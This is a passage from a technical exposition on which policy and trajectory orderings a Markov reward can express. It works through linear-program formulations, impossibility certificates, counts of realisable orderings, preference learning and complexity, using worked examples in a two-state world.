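An acceptable set divides policies into good and bad, but Alice may also care how bad the bad ones are. Suppose she accepts only $\pi_{11}$ in the two-state world. Taking $a_2$ in $s_0$ wastes a little time, while taking $a_2$ in $s_1$ breaks something. She therefore prefers $\pi_{21}$, whose only mistake is in $s_0$, to $\pi_{12}$, whose only mistake is in $s_1$. The earlier reward of 1 for $a_1$ and $-1$ for $a_2$ gives $\pi_{11}$ the highest value, but it gives $\pi_{12}$ a value of 0.526 and $\pi_{21}$ a value of $-0.526$. If Bob learns to act correctly in only one state, he can expect more reward from the policy that breaks something than from the one that wastes time.

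A policy ordering lets Alice state such preferences. For any two deterministic policies, she has three options:

- She can rank $\pi$ strictly above $\pi'$, which requires $V^{\pi}(s_0)>V^{\pi'}(s_0)$.
- She can declare a tie, which requires $V^{\pi}(s_0)=V^{\pi'}(s_0)$.
- She can leave the pair unranked, which allows either policy to have the higher value and also allows a tie.

Abel and colleagues call this a partial order, but "preorder" would be more exact, because a partial order in the usual mathematical sense has no ties between different items. They also write that Alice may "remain indifferent to the rest" of the policies. This has to mean that she leaves them unranked, because requiring them to tie would be a strong demand about policies she has no opinion on.

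To express equal realisation of an acceptable set as an ordering, Alice ties the acceptable policies, ranks each of them above every unacceptable policy, and leaves the unacceptable policies unranked among themselves. Abel and colleagues instead describe it as an ordering with two equivalence classes, the acceptable policies and all the others, which would also tie the unacceptable policies with each other. Equal realisation doesn't require that second tie. If it did, no reward could realise even $\{\pi_{11}\}$, because in the two-state world a tie among any three policies forces the fourth to tie too.

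### One constraint per statement

Lemma B.2 of the 2021 paper turns an ordering into a linear program. Its proof prints the constraints as a single chain, in which the first policy beats the second by a margin, the second beats the third, and so on. A chain covers only orderings that place all the named policies in one line. For a general ordering, each statement needs its own constraint:

$$
\begin{aligned}
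\text{maximise}\quad & \epsilon\\
\text{subject to}\quad & R\cdot\rho^{\pi}\geq R\cdot\rho^{\pi'}+\epsilon && \text{for every strict pair, } \pi \text{ above } \pi',\\
& R\cdot\rho^{\pi}=R\cdot\rho^{\pi'} && \text{for every tie},\\
& -1\leq R(s,a)\leq 1 && \text{for every state-action pair}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Unranked pairs add no constraints to the program. As before, the program's reward works if the best margin is positive, and no reward works if the best margin is zero. An ordering with only ties needs no program, because the zero reward satisfies it.

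Alice can leave out comparisons that follow from others. If she ranks five policies from best to worst, the four comparisons between neighbours imply the other six. Leaving those six out doesn't change the best margin, since a policy two places above another has a value at least $2\epsilon$ higher.

The method does not use the fringe for orderings. An ordering restricts only the pairs of policies that Alice names, so constraints on those pairs fully express the problem, and the proof of correctness does not need improving paths. Adding fringe constraints could give a wrong answer. Suppose Alice asks only that $\pi_{11}$ rank above $\pi_{22}$. A reward that ranks $\pi_{12}$ above both satisfies her, but a constraint requiring $\pi_{11}$ to rank above its neighbour $\pi_{12}$ would exclude that reward.

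The program also detects contradictory rankings. If Alice ranks $\pi$ above $\pi'$, $\pi'$ above $\pi''$ and $\pi''$ above $\pi$, the three difference vectors add up to zero, so no reward can satisfy all three preferences in any environment. A majority vote can produce such a cycle even when every voter is consistent. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, encounter this problem when they combine several people's rankings of a language model's responses. They also write one inequality with a margin for each strict preference and bound the unknown weights between $-1$ and 1. They describe each response with a list of numerical features, which takes the place of the visitation vector.

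### Eight orderings out of 24

In the two-state world, two numbers determine how the policies rank. Let

$$x=5.263\,[R(s_0,a_1)-R(s_0,a_2)],\qquad y=4.737\,[R(s_1,a_1)-R(s_1,a_2)].$$

These are the advantages of $a_1$ over $a_2$ in each state, weighted by the discounted visits to that state. The values of $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{12}$, $\pi_{21}$ and $\pi_{22}$, relative to the value of $\pi_{22}$, are $x+y$, $x$, $y$ and 0.

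Alice's preferences in the opening example give the ordering $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{21}$, $\pi_{12}$, $\pi_{22}$, from best to worst. The three comparisons become

$$x\geq\epsilon,\qquad y-x\geq\epsilon,\qquad x\geq\epsilon.$$

So $y$ must be at least $2\epsilon$. With rewards between $-1$ and 1, $y$ cannot exceed 9.474, so the best margin $\epsilon$ is 4.737. The program achieves this margin with rewards of 1 and $-1$ for the two actions in $s_1$, and 0.45 and $-0.45$ in $s_0$. The four policies then have values of 7.105, 2.368, $-2.368$ and $-7.105$, in the order Alice wanted.

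Now consider the ordering $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{22}$, $\pi_{12}$, $\pi_{21}$. It requires $x+y>0$, $-x>0$ and $x-y>0$. Multiplying these by 1, 2 and 1 and adding gives

$$(x+y)+2(-x)+(x-y)=0,$$

so the weights 1, 2 and 1 are an impossibility certificate. Gordan's theorem guarantees that one exists for every ordering of strict pairs that has no reward. If the ordering contains ties, their equations may also carry weights, of either sign.

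The values of $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$ always have the same sum as those of $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$, so the best policy must be in the same pair as the worst. If they were in different pairs, the best policy would have a higher value than the worst policy's partner, and the best policy's partner would have a higher value than the worst policy, so the sums would differ. That leaves four choices for the best policy, one for the worst, and two orders for the remaining policies, so at most $4\times 1\times 2=8$ of the 24 strict orderings are realisable. Suitable signs and sizes of $x$ and $y$ produce all eight.

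If ties are allowed, there are 75 complete rankings of four policies, and a Markov reward can express 17 of them. These are the eight strict orderings, eight rankings on the boundaries between them, and the ranking in which everything ties.

The number of realisable strict orderings depends on the transition probabilities. It is ten in the variant where $a_1$ fails in $s_0$ with probability 0.2. One of the two new orderings is $\pi_{21}$, $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{12}$, $\pi_{22}$. In this ordering, $a_1$ is the worse action in $s_0$ if the agent takes $a_1$ in $s_1$, and the better action if it takes $a_2$ there. This can happen because $a_1$ earns slightly more reward in $s_0$ but makes the agent visit $s_1$ less often. If the reward in $s_1$ is high, the agent loses more from the missed visits than it gains in $s_0$.

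The share of realisable orderings falls quickly with more states. In the three-state cycle, each state has its own advantage. A strict ordering of the eight policies depends on the signs of the three advantages, their ranking by absolute value, and whether the largest absolute value exceeds the sum of the other two. This gives $8\times 6\times 2=96$ realisable orderings out of 40,320, or one in 420.

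Nasipuri and colleagues illustrate the same restriction with three responses described by a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can only rise or fall as the feature increases, so it can produce only two of the six rankings. They add that most rankings are unavailable whenever the number of candidates exceeds the number of features by more than one. This is true when the candidates greatly outnumber the features, but it can fail when the difference is small. For example, five candidates with three features can allow 72 of the 120 rankings.

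Some groups of policies below the limit can be ranked in any order. One such group is any policy that reaches every state, together with all its neighbours. If Alice gives that policy's own actions a reward of 0, each neighbour's value is the reward for the one action it changes, multiplied by a positive weight, so she can set each neighbour's value separately. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, this group has 31 policies, and she can rank them in any order, including ties.

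### Is a task an ordering or a set of optimal policies?

Skalse and Abate argue that a task should be an ordering of all policies. In complex environments such as robotics, a learning algorithm usually cannot find the optimal policy, so the reward must also correctly rank the suboptimal policies the algorithm might produce. They add that if a task specified only an optimal policy, asking whether a reward can express it would be trivial, because every deterministic policy is optimal under some reward. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying objectives and also adopt the ordering view because training may not reach the optimum. In that case, they expect a reward with the right ordering to give a better training signal than one that only has the right optimal policy.

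The triviality objection applies to tasks that consist of one optimal policy, but not to acceptable sets, since no Markov reward separates $\{\pi_{12},\pi_{21}\}$ from the other policies. The argument from imperfect learners is stronger. The opening example supports it by showing that two rewards can have the same best policy but rank mistakes differently.

Still, there are good reasons to ask for less than a complete ordering, since each extra requirement can rule out rewards but never add any. In the three-state cycle, all eight single policies can be made uniquely optimal, but only one in 420 complete strict orderings has a reward. A designer who insists on a complete ordering may get the answer $\bot$ because of a distinction between two terrible policies that Bob would never adopt. Alice may also not have an opinion on every comparison that a complete ordering requires. Abel and colleagues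 defend their range of task types partly by arguing that acceptable sets can be simple while orderings can be complex. They count Bob as having solved an acceptable-set task once he finds any policy on the list, and if he can do that, the order of the remaining policies no longer matters.

A correct ordering doesn't guarantee good behaviour from an imperfect learner either. The ordering determines which of two policies has the higher value but not by how much, so the gap may be too small for Bob to notice. He may also stop at a policy because his algorithm estimates that every small change would make it worse, even if the reward correctly ranks the policies he never tries.

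Partial orderings avoid much of this conflict and combine well with the fringe. Alice can require her acceptable policies to beat the fringe, then add a few strict pairs among the unacceptable ones. The fringe theorem still applies because it holds for every reward that satisfies the fringe constraints, including those that also satisfy the extra pairs. In the textbook grid, one acceptable policy and ten preferences between bad policies take at most 37 inequalities. An ordering alone would need a separate inequality for the acceptable policy against each of the 262,143 others. To use this approach, Alice needs a good guess about which mistakes Bob is likely to make.

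### The size of a full ordering

Lemma B.2 gives a running time polynomial in $N$, the number of constraints in the ordering, if rewards can be any real numbers. The problem becomes hard if only finitely many reward values are permitted. But $N$ can be very large, because a full ordering ranks all $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies. There are 1,048,576 of these for 10 states and 4 actions, and about $1.1\times10^{12}$ for 20 states and 4 actions.

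A computer could handle the smaller case, where the program for a strict ordering has 1,048,575 inequalities, 40 unknown rewards and one unknown margin. Writing down the ordering is harder for Alice, because sorting more than a million policies by comparing two at a time can take more than 19 million judgements. At one per second without a break, that would take her over seven months.

The margin also shrinks. With rewards between $-1$ and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the values of the best and worst policies differ by at most 20. A strict ordering of 1,048,576 policies must fit 1,048,575 gaps into that range, so the margin is at most $1.9\times10^{-5}$. For 20 states, the limit is about $1.8\times10^{-11}$, far below the tolerance of ordinary solvers.

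Markov rewards can produce almost none of the possible strict orderings of all policies. For each pair of policies, a flat boundary separates the rewards that favour one from the rewards that favour the other. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are about $5.5\times10^{11}$ pairs, but rewards can affect the comparisons in only 30 independent directions. The boundaries therefore create fewer than $10^{310}$ regions, each giving one ordering, whereas the number of possible strict orderings has more than 5.8 million digits.

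### What an ordering reveals about the reward

If the only requirement in the two-state world is that $\pi_{11}$ be optimal, $x$ and $y$ can be any positive numbers. Requiring the ordering $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{21}$, $\pi_{12}$, $\pi_{22}$ narrows this to $0<x<y$. Neither condition fixes the ratio of $x$ to $y$.

A complete ordering that includes randomised policies does determine the ratio of $y$ to $x$, leaving only their overall scale unknown. A policy that takes $a_1$ with probability $p$ in $s_0$ and $q$ in $s_1$ has value $px+qy$, measured from $\pi_{22}$. Under the reward found above, $y$ is twice $x$, so $\pi_{12}$ ties with the policy that takes $a_2$ in $s_0$ and takes $a_1$ with probability one half in $s_1$. If $y$ were three times $x$, the tie would occur at a probability of one third. The ratio can be calculated from any such tie.

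The general result appears in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), which credits the proof to earlier work by Skalse and Abate. Two rewards give the same complete ordering exactly when one can turn into the other through three kinds of change:

- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Redistribution changes how the reward depends on the next state without changing its average. It makes no difference to rewards on state-action pairs.
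- Potential shaping picks a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$.

The terms added by shaping cancel along any path, except for $-\Phi(s_0)$ at the start. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, every policy's value therefore shifts by the same amount. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that adding a fixed function $F$ to the reward preserves the ordering of policies for every original reward exactly when all policies are equally good under $F$ alone. The reward can change much more if only the optimal policies have to stay the same. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), one can then choose a new value for each state and adjust the rewards to fit, as long as the same actions remain optimal.

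*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves a one-step version for language models. It treats a model as a randomised policy that chooses a response to each prompt. A complete ordering of models that satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory fixes the reward up to a single positive scale factor and a separate added constant for each prompt. Rankings of the responses to each prompt are not enough, because they do not show whether an improvement on one prompt outweighs a loss on another. Similarly, Bob cannot work out whether $\pi_{12}$ or $\pi_{21}$ is worse just from knowing that $a_1$ is better in both states of the two-state world.

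Including randomised policies also makes some orderings impossible to express with a Markov reward. Suppose Alice cares first about $a_1$ in $s_0$, and uses $a_1$ in $s_1$ only to break ties. For the four deterministic policies, $x=2$ and $y=1$ give the right order. With randomised policies, even the smallest increase in the probability of $a_1$ in $s_0$ must outweigh any decrease in $s_1$, and no finite ratio of $x$ to $y$ achieves that. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward expresses such strict priorities over all policies, except in degenerate cases. For a finite list of policies, such a reward always exists, because Alice can add the lower-priority reward to the higher-priority one with a small enough weight.

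## How does the method extend to orderings of trajectories?

To rank policies, Alice has to work out what each would do in every state. It is often easier to watch recordings of what an agent did and say which she prefers. The third kind of task that Abel and colleagues study uses these judgements.

A trajectory of length $N$ is a sequence of $N$ state-action pairs that begins in the start state. A trajectory ordering ranks trajectories of the same length and, like a policy ordering, can include ties and leave some pairs of trajectories unranked. For example, an ordering could rank trajectories that safely reach a goal within thirty steps highest, followed by those that only reach a subgoal within twenty steps.

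A reward realises the ordering if the discounted returns of the trajectories respect it:

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t).$$

The formula contains no expectation, because a trajectory records what actually happened.

### Counting pairs along a trajectory

The discounted count vector $c^{\tau}$ has one entry per state-action pair. The entry for $(s,a)$ is the sum of $\gamma^t$ over the steps $t$ at which the pair occurs, so $G(\tau)=R\cdot c^{\tau}$. Alice computes $c^{\tau}$ by adding $N$ numbers, without solving any equations. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, use the same vector to learn rewards from people's comparisons.

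In the two-state world, let $\tau_{ij}$ be the two-step trajectory that takes $a_i$ in $s_0$ and then $a_j$ in $s_1$. The count vectors are:

| Trajectory | $(s_0,a_1)$ | $(s_0,a_2)$ | $(s_1,a_1)$ | $(s_1,a_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau_{11}$ | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| $\tau_{12}$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| $\tau_{21}$ | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| $\tau_{22}$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The linear program for policy orderings now carries over, with count vectors in place of visitation vectors. Each strict pair, $\tau$ above $\tau'$, gives the constraint

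$$R\cdot c^{\tau'}+\epsilon\leq R\cdot c^{\tau}.$$

Lemma B.3 of the 2021 paper describes this program, but the printed version has two slips. The first is in the inequality, which reads $\tau_i\cdot R-\tau_j\cdot R\leq\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a non-negative number to be maximised. Every reward satisfies this once $\epsilon$ is large enough, so the printed constraints have a solution even if Alice ranks each of two trajectories above the other. Forcing a strict gap requires adding $\epsilon$ to the worse trajectory's return, as in the program above.

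The second slip is the lemma's description of $R$ as "a length N state-action vector". A Markov reward has one entry per state-action pair, so the textbook grid has 36 unknown rewards whether the trajectory length $N$ is 2 or 200. A vector with one entry per time step would give every trajectory the same return.

Both errors are easy to fix, and the program is still polynomial in the size of Alice's list, as the lemma concludes. But the list can be enormous if she wants to rank every trajectory. With four moves and thirty steps, there are about $1.2\times10^{18}$ action sequences.

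### The transition probabilities drop out

Alice needs the transition probabilities to compute a policy's visitation vector, because the vector predicts where the policy will take the agent. She doesn't need them for a trajectory, which already records where the agent went. With rewards on state-action pairs, the answer depends only on the listed trajectories and the discount factor, so Alice can run the program without knowing how the environment works. However, she may then rank trajectories that can never occur, and a requirement about an impossible trajectory can make the program return $\bot$ for an ordering that would otherwise be realisable.

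When Alice compares policies, she can replace a reward that also depends on the next state with its average over the possible next states. She can't always do this when she compares trajectories, because averaging changes their individual returns. Suppose the agent bets on heads or tails, and a fair coin then sends it to state H or state T. Alice ranks the two trajectories in which it wins above the two in which it loses. A reward of 1 for a bet followed by the matching state produces this ranking. Averaged over the coin, that reward becomes 0.5 for either bet, and all four trajectories tie. No reward on state-action pairs can produce Alice's ranking, because the two winning trajectories together contain the same pairs, at the same steps, as the two losing ones.

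### A failure in two steps

To prove that some trajectory orderings have no Markov reward, Abel and colleagues adapt their XOR set of policies. Alice ranks $\tau_{12}$ and $\tau_{21}$, which switch actions, above $\tau_{11}$ and $\tau_{22}$, which repeat them. Two of her demands, $\tau_{12}$ above $\tau_{11}$ and $\tau_{21}$ above $\tau_{22}$, give the same inequalities as for the policies, with a factor of 0.9 instead of 4.737. These inequalities again cancel when added, so a weight of 1 on each is an impossibility certificate. In the table, the first and last rows add up to $(1,1,0.9,0.9)$, and so do the middle two. With another discount factor $\gamma$, both sums are $(1,1,\gamma,\gamma)$, and the ordering still has no Markov reward.

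Alice's demands contain no cycle, and in some settings that would be enough for a reward to express them. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that, when no two responses are equally preferred, a reward that scores each response of a language model separately can capture the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. The same holds for trajectories of length 1, since each is a single pair with its own reward. Longer trajectories can share pairs, so raising the return of one can raise the return of another.

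### The same pairs in a different order

Two trajectories of length 3 in the two-state world can contain the same three state-action pairs in a different order. Both are in $s_0$ at steps 0 and 2 and take $a_1$ at step 1. The first takes $a_1$ at step 0 and $a_2$ at step 2, and the second does the reverse. If the reward is 1 for $a_1$ in $s_0$ and 0 otherwise, the first returns 1 and the second 0.81, so a reward can separate them with discounting. Because the trajectories are finite, discounting can be dropped. Both then have the count vector $(1,1,1,0)$, so they have equal returns under every reward.

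Discounting gives Alice only limited control over order, because the return is always higher when the higher-reward state-action pair comes first. Suppose she wants the agent to take $a_1$ in $s_0$ exactly once, and early. She ranks "$a_1$, then $a_2$" above both "$a_2$, then $a_1$" and "$a_1$ both times". With $d=R(s_0,a_1)-R(s_0,a_2)$, the first preference requires $0.19\,d>0$ and the second requires $-0.81\,d>0$. Multiplying the first inequality by 81 and the second by 19, then adding them, gives $0>0$, so no Markov reward expresses "once, and as soon as possible" here.

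### Why the policies may still rank differently

A reward that realises Alice's trajectory ordering can still rank policies in a way she dislikes, partly because a policy's value is an average over the trajectories it may produce. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, describe a car whose return is 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and $-50$ for a crash. A driver who crashes one time in ten and otherwise drives safely has an expected return of 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked. If a crash has a return of $-100$ instead, the order of the three trajectories is the same, but the driver's expected return falls to $-1$, which is lower than the return for staying parked.

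Alice can settle such cases by also ranking mixtures of trajectories. The count vector of a mixture is the weighted average of its members' count vectors, so a preference such as "staying parked is better than a 10% risk of crashing" adds one more linear inequality.

Policies also keep running after step $N$, which can change their ranking. Let the reward in the two-state world be 1 for $a_1$ in $s_0$, 1.5 for $a_1$ in $s_1$ and 0 for $a_2$. Over three steps, $\pi_{12}$ collects $1+0.81=1.81$ and $\pi_{21}$ collects $0.9\times1.5=1.35$. Over an infinite horizon, their values are 5.26 and 7.11, so the ranking reverses. The first three steps include two visits to $s_0$ and only one to $s_1$, so they give $s_0$ too much weight.

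A large margin prevents this when transitions and policies are deterministic, so that each policy produces one trajectory. With rewards between $-1$ and 1, the steps after $N$ change the gap between two policies by at most $2\gamma^N/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 0.85 for $N=30$ and $\gamma=0.9$. If the program's margin is larger than this bound, policies rank in the same order as their listed trajectories.

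Two rewards can rank all policies the same way but rank trajectories of fixed length differently. Potential shaping, for example, never changes how policies rank, but over $N$ steps it adds a term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ to the return, where $s_N$ is the final state. With $N=10$ and $\gamma=0.9$, a trajectory that ends in a state of potential 10 gains 3.49 relative to one that ends in a state of potential 0, which can change their order.

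### Learning rewards from human comparisons

Comparisons of trajectories are also the raw material of preference-based reinforcement learning, where people compare short recordings and an algorithm fits a reward to their answers. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes the usual method. It assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$ with probability

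$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G(\tau)-G(\tau'))}},$$

and looks for the reward that makes the recorded answers most probable. Under this model people make mistakes, mostly when the two returns are close.

Alice's program is the noise-free case. It treats every answer as a constraint and returns $\bot$ if no reward satisfies them all, whereas a statistical fit returns the reward that best fits the answers. Suppose the data contain "$\tau_{12}$ over $\tau_{11}$" three times and "$\tau_{21}$ over $\tau_{22}$" once. The best fit gives $a_2$ in $s_1$ an advantage of $\ln 3\approx1.10$ in discounted return. It then predicts that Alice prefers $\tau_{22}$ to $\tau_{21}$ with probability 3/4, although she said the opposite. The fit treats her fourth answer as a probable mistake, but she may have meant all four.

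In another respect, the statistical model is stricter than the program, because the strengths of preferences must be consistent as well as their directions. If people choose A over B and B over C 70% of the time each, Bradley-Terry requires them to choose A over C about 84% of the time. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) studies this condition for preferences pooled from many people, and uses an "agreement cost" to measure the misfit that remains when no reward satisfies it.

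Both approaches can handle rankings of more than two trajectories. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers either extend Bradley-Terry to whole rankings, using Plackett-Luce models, or split each ranking into all its pairs. A strict ranking of ten trajectories gives 45 pairs, but the linear program needs only the nine comparisons between neighbours in the ranking.

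A linear program can also tolerate conflicting answers. Kim and colleagues let the return of the trajectory judged worse exceed that of the one judged better by at most a chosen slack. Noisy data requires some slack, because minimizing the errors can leave only degenerate rewards, such as zero everywhere. Alice's program corresponds to making the slack as negative as possible, and her margin is its absolute value. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, the linear program needed fewer comparisons than a Bradley-Terry method to reach a given error. But the simulated judges always chose the trajectory with the higher return, which favors a method that treats answers as correct.

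Muslimani and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a score between $-1$ and 1 for how well a reward's ranking agrees with a person's. In a study with 11 practitioners, participants picked a reward that trained good policies 41% more often when they saw this score. The score doesn't help with the two-step failure, because Alice's four comparisons form two opposite pairs. Any reward therefore gets as many wrong as right and scores 0, unless it ties all four trajectories, which leaves the score undefined.

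Some recent methods assume that a suitable reward exists. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, ask people to rate single trajectories, for instance as bad, neutral or good, and train a reward whose returns put the classes in the right order. They prove that the best solutions of their training objective are exactly the rewards that produce this ordering, with trajectories in the same class left unranked. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no noise and that the person's true reward is among the candidates. The training error stays above zero if no candidate fits, but stopping training too early can have the same effect. In their study, the eight participants each used between 4 and 12 rating classes and often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns under the task's built-in reward. Agents trained on the learned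 rewards still performed better than agents trained with an earlier rating-based method.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) avoids conflicts by choosing which questions to put to the person. Its reward is a weighted sum of a few measured outcomes, such as the duration and cost of a trip. Each answer rules out the weights on one side of a plane, and the next question is chosen so that its plane passes through the middle of the remaining weights. Some weights therefore survive whichever answer the person gives, so the procedure cannot reveal that no weights fit. For Alice's two-step ordering, the procedure would never include a question about $\tau_{21}$ and $\tau_{22}$ after she says she prefers $\tau_{12}$ to $\tau_{11}$, because the first answer already determines the second under any reward of the assumed form.

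### Preferences that need no reward

Bob can still have an optimal policy when no reward expresses an ordering. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* studies preferences over probability distributions of trajectories without assuming that they come from a reward. An optimal policy exists if every pair of distributions can be compared, the preferences are transitive, and mixing preserves them, meaning that if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery between B and C is at least as good as a lottery between A and C with the same probabilities.

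The two-step failure fits this description if Alice ranks distributions by the probability that the agent switches actions. Bob behaves optimally by taking either action first and the other second, which requires him to remember his first action. The paper also proves that a Markov reward cannot express preferences that depend on anything other than how often each pair occurs, with later steps discounted. Alice's preferences do, as the coin flips in the XOR example showed.

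A reward that depended on the history would express her preference, but even such a reward can't express some preferences. Suppose Alice first compares the probability of a crash and looks at travel time only to break exact ties. As with randomised policies, no reward expresses such a strict priority over all distributions, but an optimal policy still exists. This result depends on the mixing condition. The paper constructs complete and transitive preferences that violate it, under which the best plan at the start requires an action that is no longer best after a certain outcome of the first step, so no policy is optimal throughout.

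## Which versions of the problem stay easy and which become hard?

The linear programs for acceptable sets, policy orderings and trajectory orderings run in polynomial time. The running time grows with the length of the input, so how much this helps Alice depends on how she writes down her task.

### What the running time is measured in

The input consists of an environment and a task. The environment is a table of $|S|^2|A|$ transition probabilities, a discount factor and a start state. The task is an explicit list of policies, each with $|S|$ entries. The probabilities and the discount factor must be rational, and the digits needed to write them count towards the length of the input. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) similarly states that for ordinary planning, where the reward is known and the policy is not, linear programming takes polynomial time in the length of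 the description if all parameters are rational.

Counting digits matters because the numbers inside the program can be far smaller than the numbers in the input. In the earlier example of a room at least 200 steps away, the margin contained the factor $0.9^{200}$, which an ordinary solver rounds to zero. Writing it exactly as the fraction $9^{200}/10^{200}$ takes about 400 digits. The number of digits grows linearly with the number of steps, so an exact solver can handle such fractions in polynomial time.

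For policy orderings, Abel and colleagues count about $N$ steps for computing all the visitation vectors, where $N$ is the largest of the numbers of states, actions and comparisons. That is too few, because with ten states, ten actions and one comparison, $N$ is 10, but the table of transition probabilities alone has 1,000 entries. The true count is still polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and comparisons, so their conclusion holds.

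The main limitation is the length of the list of acceptable policies. Suppose Alice accepts every policy that never enters the fire in the textbook grid. If moves never fail, only two of the 36 state-action pairs lead into the fire, and any policy that avoids both is acceptable, so there are at least $3\times3\times4^7=147{,}456$ acceptable policies. A grid with 40 free cells and two such moves has at least $6.8\times10^{23}$, so even a running time polynomial in the length of the list is impractical.

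The task is still easy, because a reward of $-1$ for the two moves into the fire and 0 for everything else realises it in any grid of this kind. This is the allowed-actions reward again, and Alice can write it down without listing any policies. A problem with a short description of a huge acceptable set can therefore be easy, though a later example shows that such a problem can also be very hard.

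### Restrictions that keep the program linear

Alice may be limited to certain rewards. Many such limits only add linear equations or inequalities to the program, so the problem stays easy, although the answer may change from a reward to $\bot$.

Upper and lower bounds on the reward don't change the answer, since Alice can shift and rescale any suitable reward to fit them. They matter if she also requires a minimum margin. For $\{\pi_{11}\}$ in the two-state world, rewards between $-1$ and 1 allow a margin of at most 9.474, so she can't get 10. Bounds also matter if some rewards are already fixed. If taking $a_2$ in $s_0$ earns a bonus of 1 that Alice can't remove and taking $a_1$ there must earn 0, no choice of the other rewards realises $\{\pi_{11}\}$.

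Some designers attach rewards to states only. This adds the equations $R(s,a)=R(s,a')$ for all actions in each state, reducing the number of unknowns from $|S||A|$ to $|S|$. The fringe theorem still applies, but fewer tasks have a reward. In the two-state world, all four policies tie under any state-only reward, so the only acceptable set that has such a reward is the one containing all four.

A reward that depends only on the next state is no more expressive than one that depends only on the current state. Along any sequence of states,

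$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_{t+1})=\frac{1}{\gamma}\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t)-R(s_0)\right).$$

Every policy starts in the same state $s_0$, so making the reward depend on the next state instead of the current one subtracts the same constant from every policy's value and then multiplies the result by the same positive number.

At the other extreme, a reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state together. This adds no new rankings of policies in a single environment, but it can when there are several environments.

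### One reward for several environments

Alice may have to write one reward before she knows which of several environments Bob will face. Proposition 4.6 of the 2021 paper covers this case if the environments share their states and actions. Alice combines the constraints for every environment into one linear program. This multiplies the number of constraints by the number of environments but adds no unknown rewards, so the running time remains polynomial. In the version with a threshold $c$, each environment needs its own.

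A second environment changes the two-state world so that both actions in $s_1$ keep the agent there. The agent visits $s_0$ once and then stays in $s_1$, so the discounted weights of $s_0$ and $s_1$ are 1 and 9 instead of 5.263 and 4.737. For $\{\pi_{11}\}$, a reward of 1 for $a_1$ and $-1$ for $a_2$ works in both environments. The best margin falls from 9.474 to 2 because $\pi_{21}$ differs from $\pi_{11}$ only in $s_0$, which the agent now visits only once.

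The pooled program can fail even when each environment has a suitable reward of its own (Theorem 4.7). Abel and colleagues prove this with an example that has three states and two actions. From $s_0$, both actions lead to $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability. In the first environment, when the agent is in $s_1$ or $s_2$, $a_1$ keeps it there and $a_2$ moves it to the other one. In the second environment, these effects are swapped. Alice accepts the two policies that take $a_1$ in $s_1$ and $a_2$ in $s_2$, which differ only in $s_0$.

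These policies end up in $s_1$ forever in the first environment and in $s_2$ forever in the second. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 1 in $s_1$, $-1$ in $s_2$ and 0 in $s_0$ gives the acceptable policies a value of 18.05 in the first environment, where no other policy has a value above 0. In the second, the same reward gives them a value of $-18.05$, the lowest of all. Reversing the signs makes the reward work in the second environment but fail in the first. No state-only reward can work in both, since the reward in $s_1$ would have to be both higher and lower than the reward in $s_2$.

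The example depends on the restriction to state-only rewards. If the reward may depend on the action, Alice can give 0 to both actions in $s_0$, to $a_1$ in $s_1$ and to $a_2$ in $s_2$, and $-1$ to the other two state-action pairs. The acceptable policies then earn 0 in both environments and every other policy earns less. The same reasoning applies to equal realisation in general if every policy reaches every state in each environment. The allowed actions then depend only on Alice's list, so if the list has an equal realisation in one environment, there is a single reward that works in all of them.

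Abel and colleagues suspect that similar failures exist for richer rewards. They do, at least for policy orderings. Suppose Alice ranks $\pi_{11}$ above $\pi_{12}$ and requires $\pi_{12}$ to tie with $\pi_{21}$. Write $\Delta_0$ and $\Delta_1$ for the amounts by which $a_1$ pays more than $a_2$ in $s_0$ and $s_1$. The first demand means $\Delta_1>0$ in both environments. The tie requires

$$5.263\,\Delta_0=4.737\,\Delta_1\ \text{ in the two-state world,}\qquad \Delta_0=9\,\Delta_1\ \text{ if the agent never leaves } s_1.$$

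The first equation gives $\Delta_0=0.9\,\Delta_1$. Each environment has a suitable reward, for instance with $\Delta_0=0.9$ and $\Delta_1=1$ in the first and $\Delta_0=9$ and $\Delta_1=1$ in the second. Together, the two equations imply $\Delta_1=0$, which contradicts $\Delta_1>0$.

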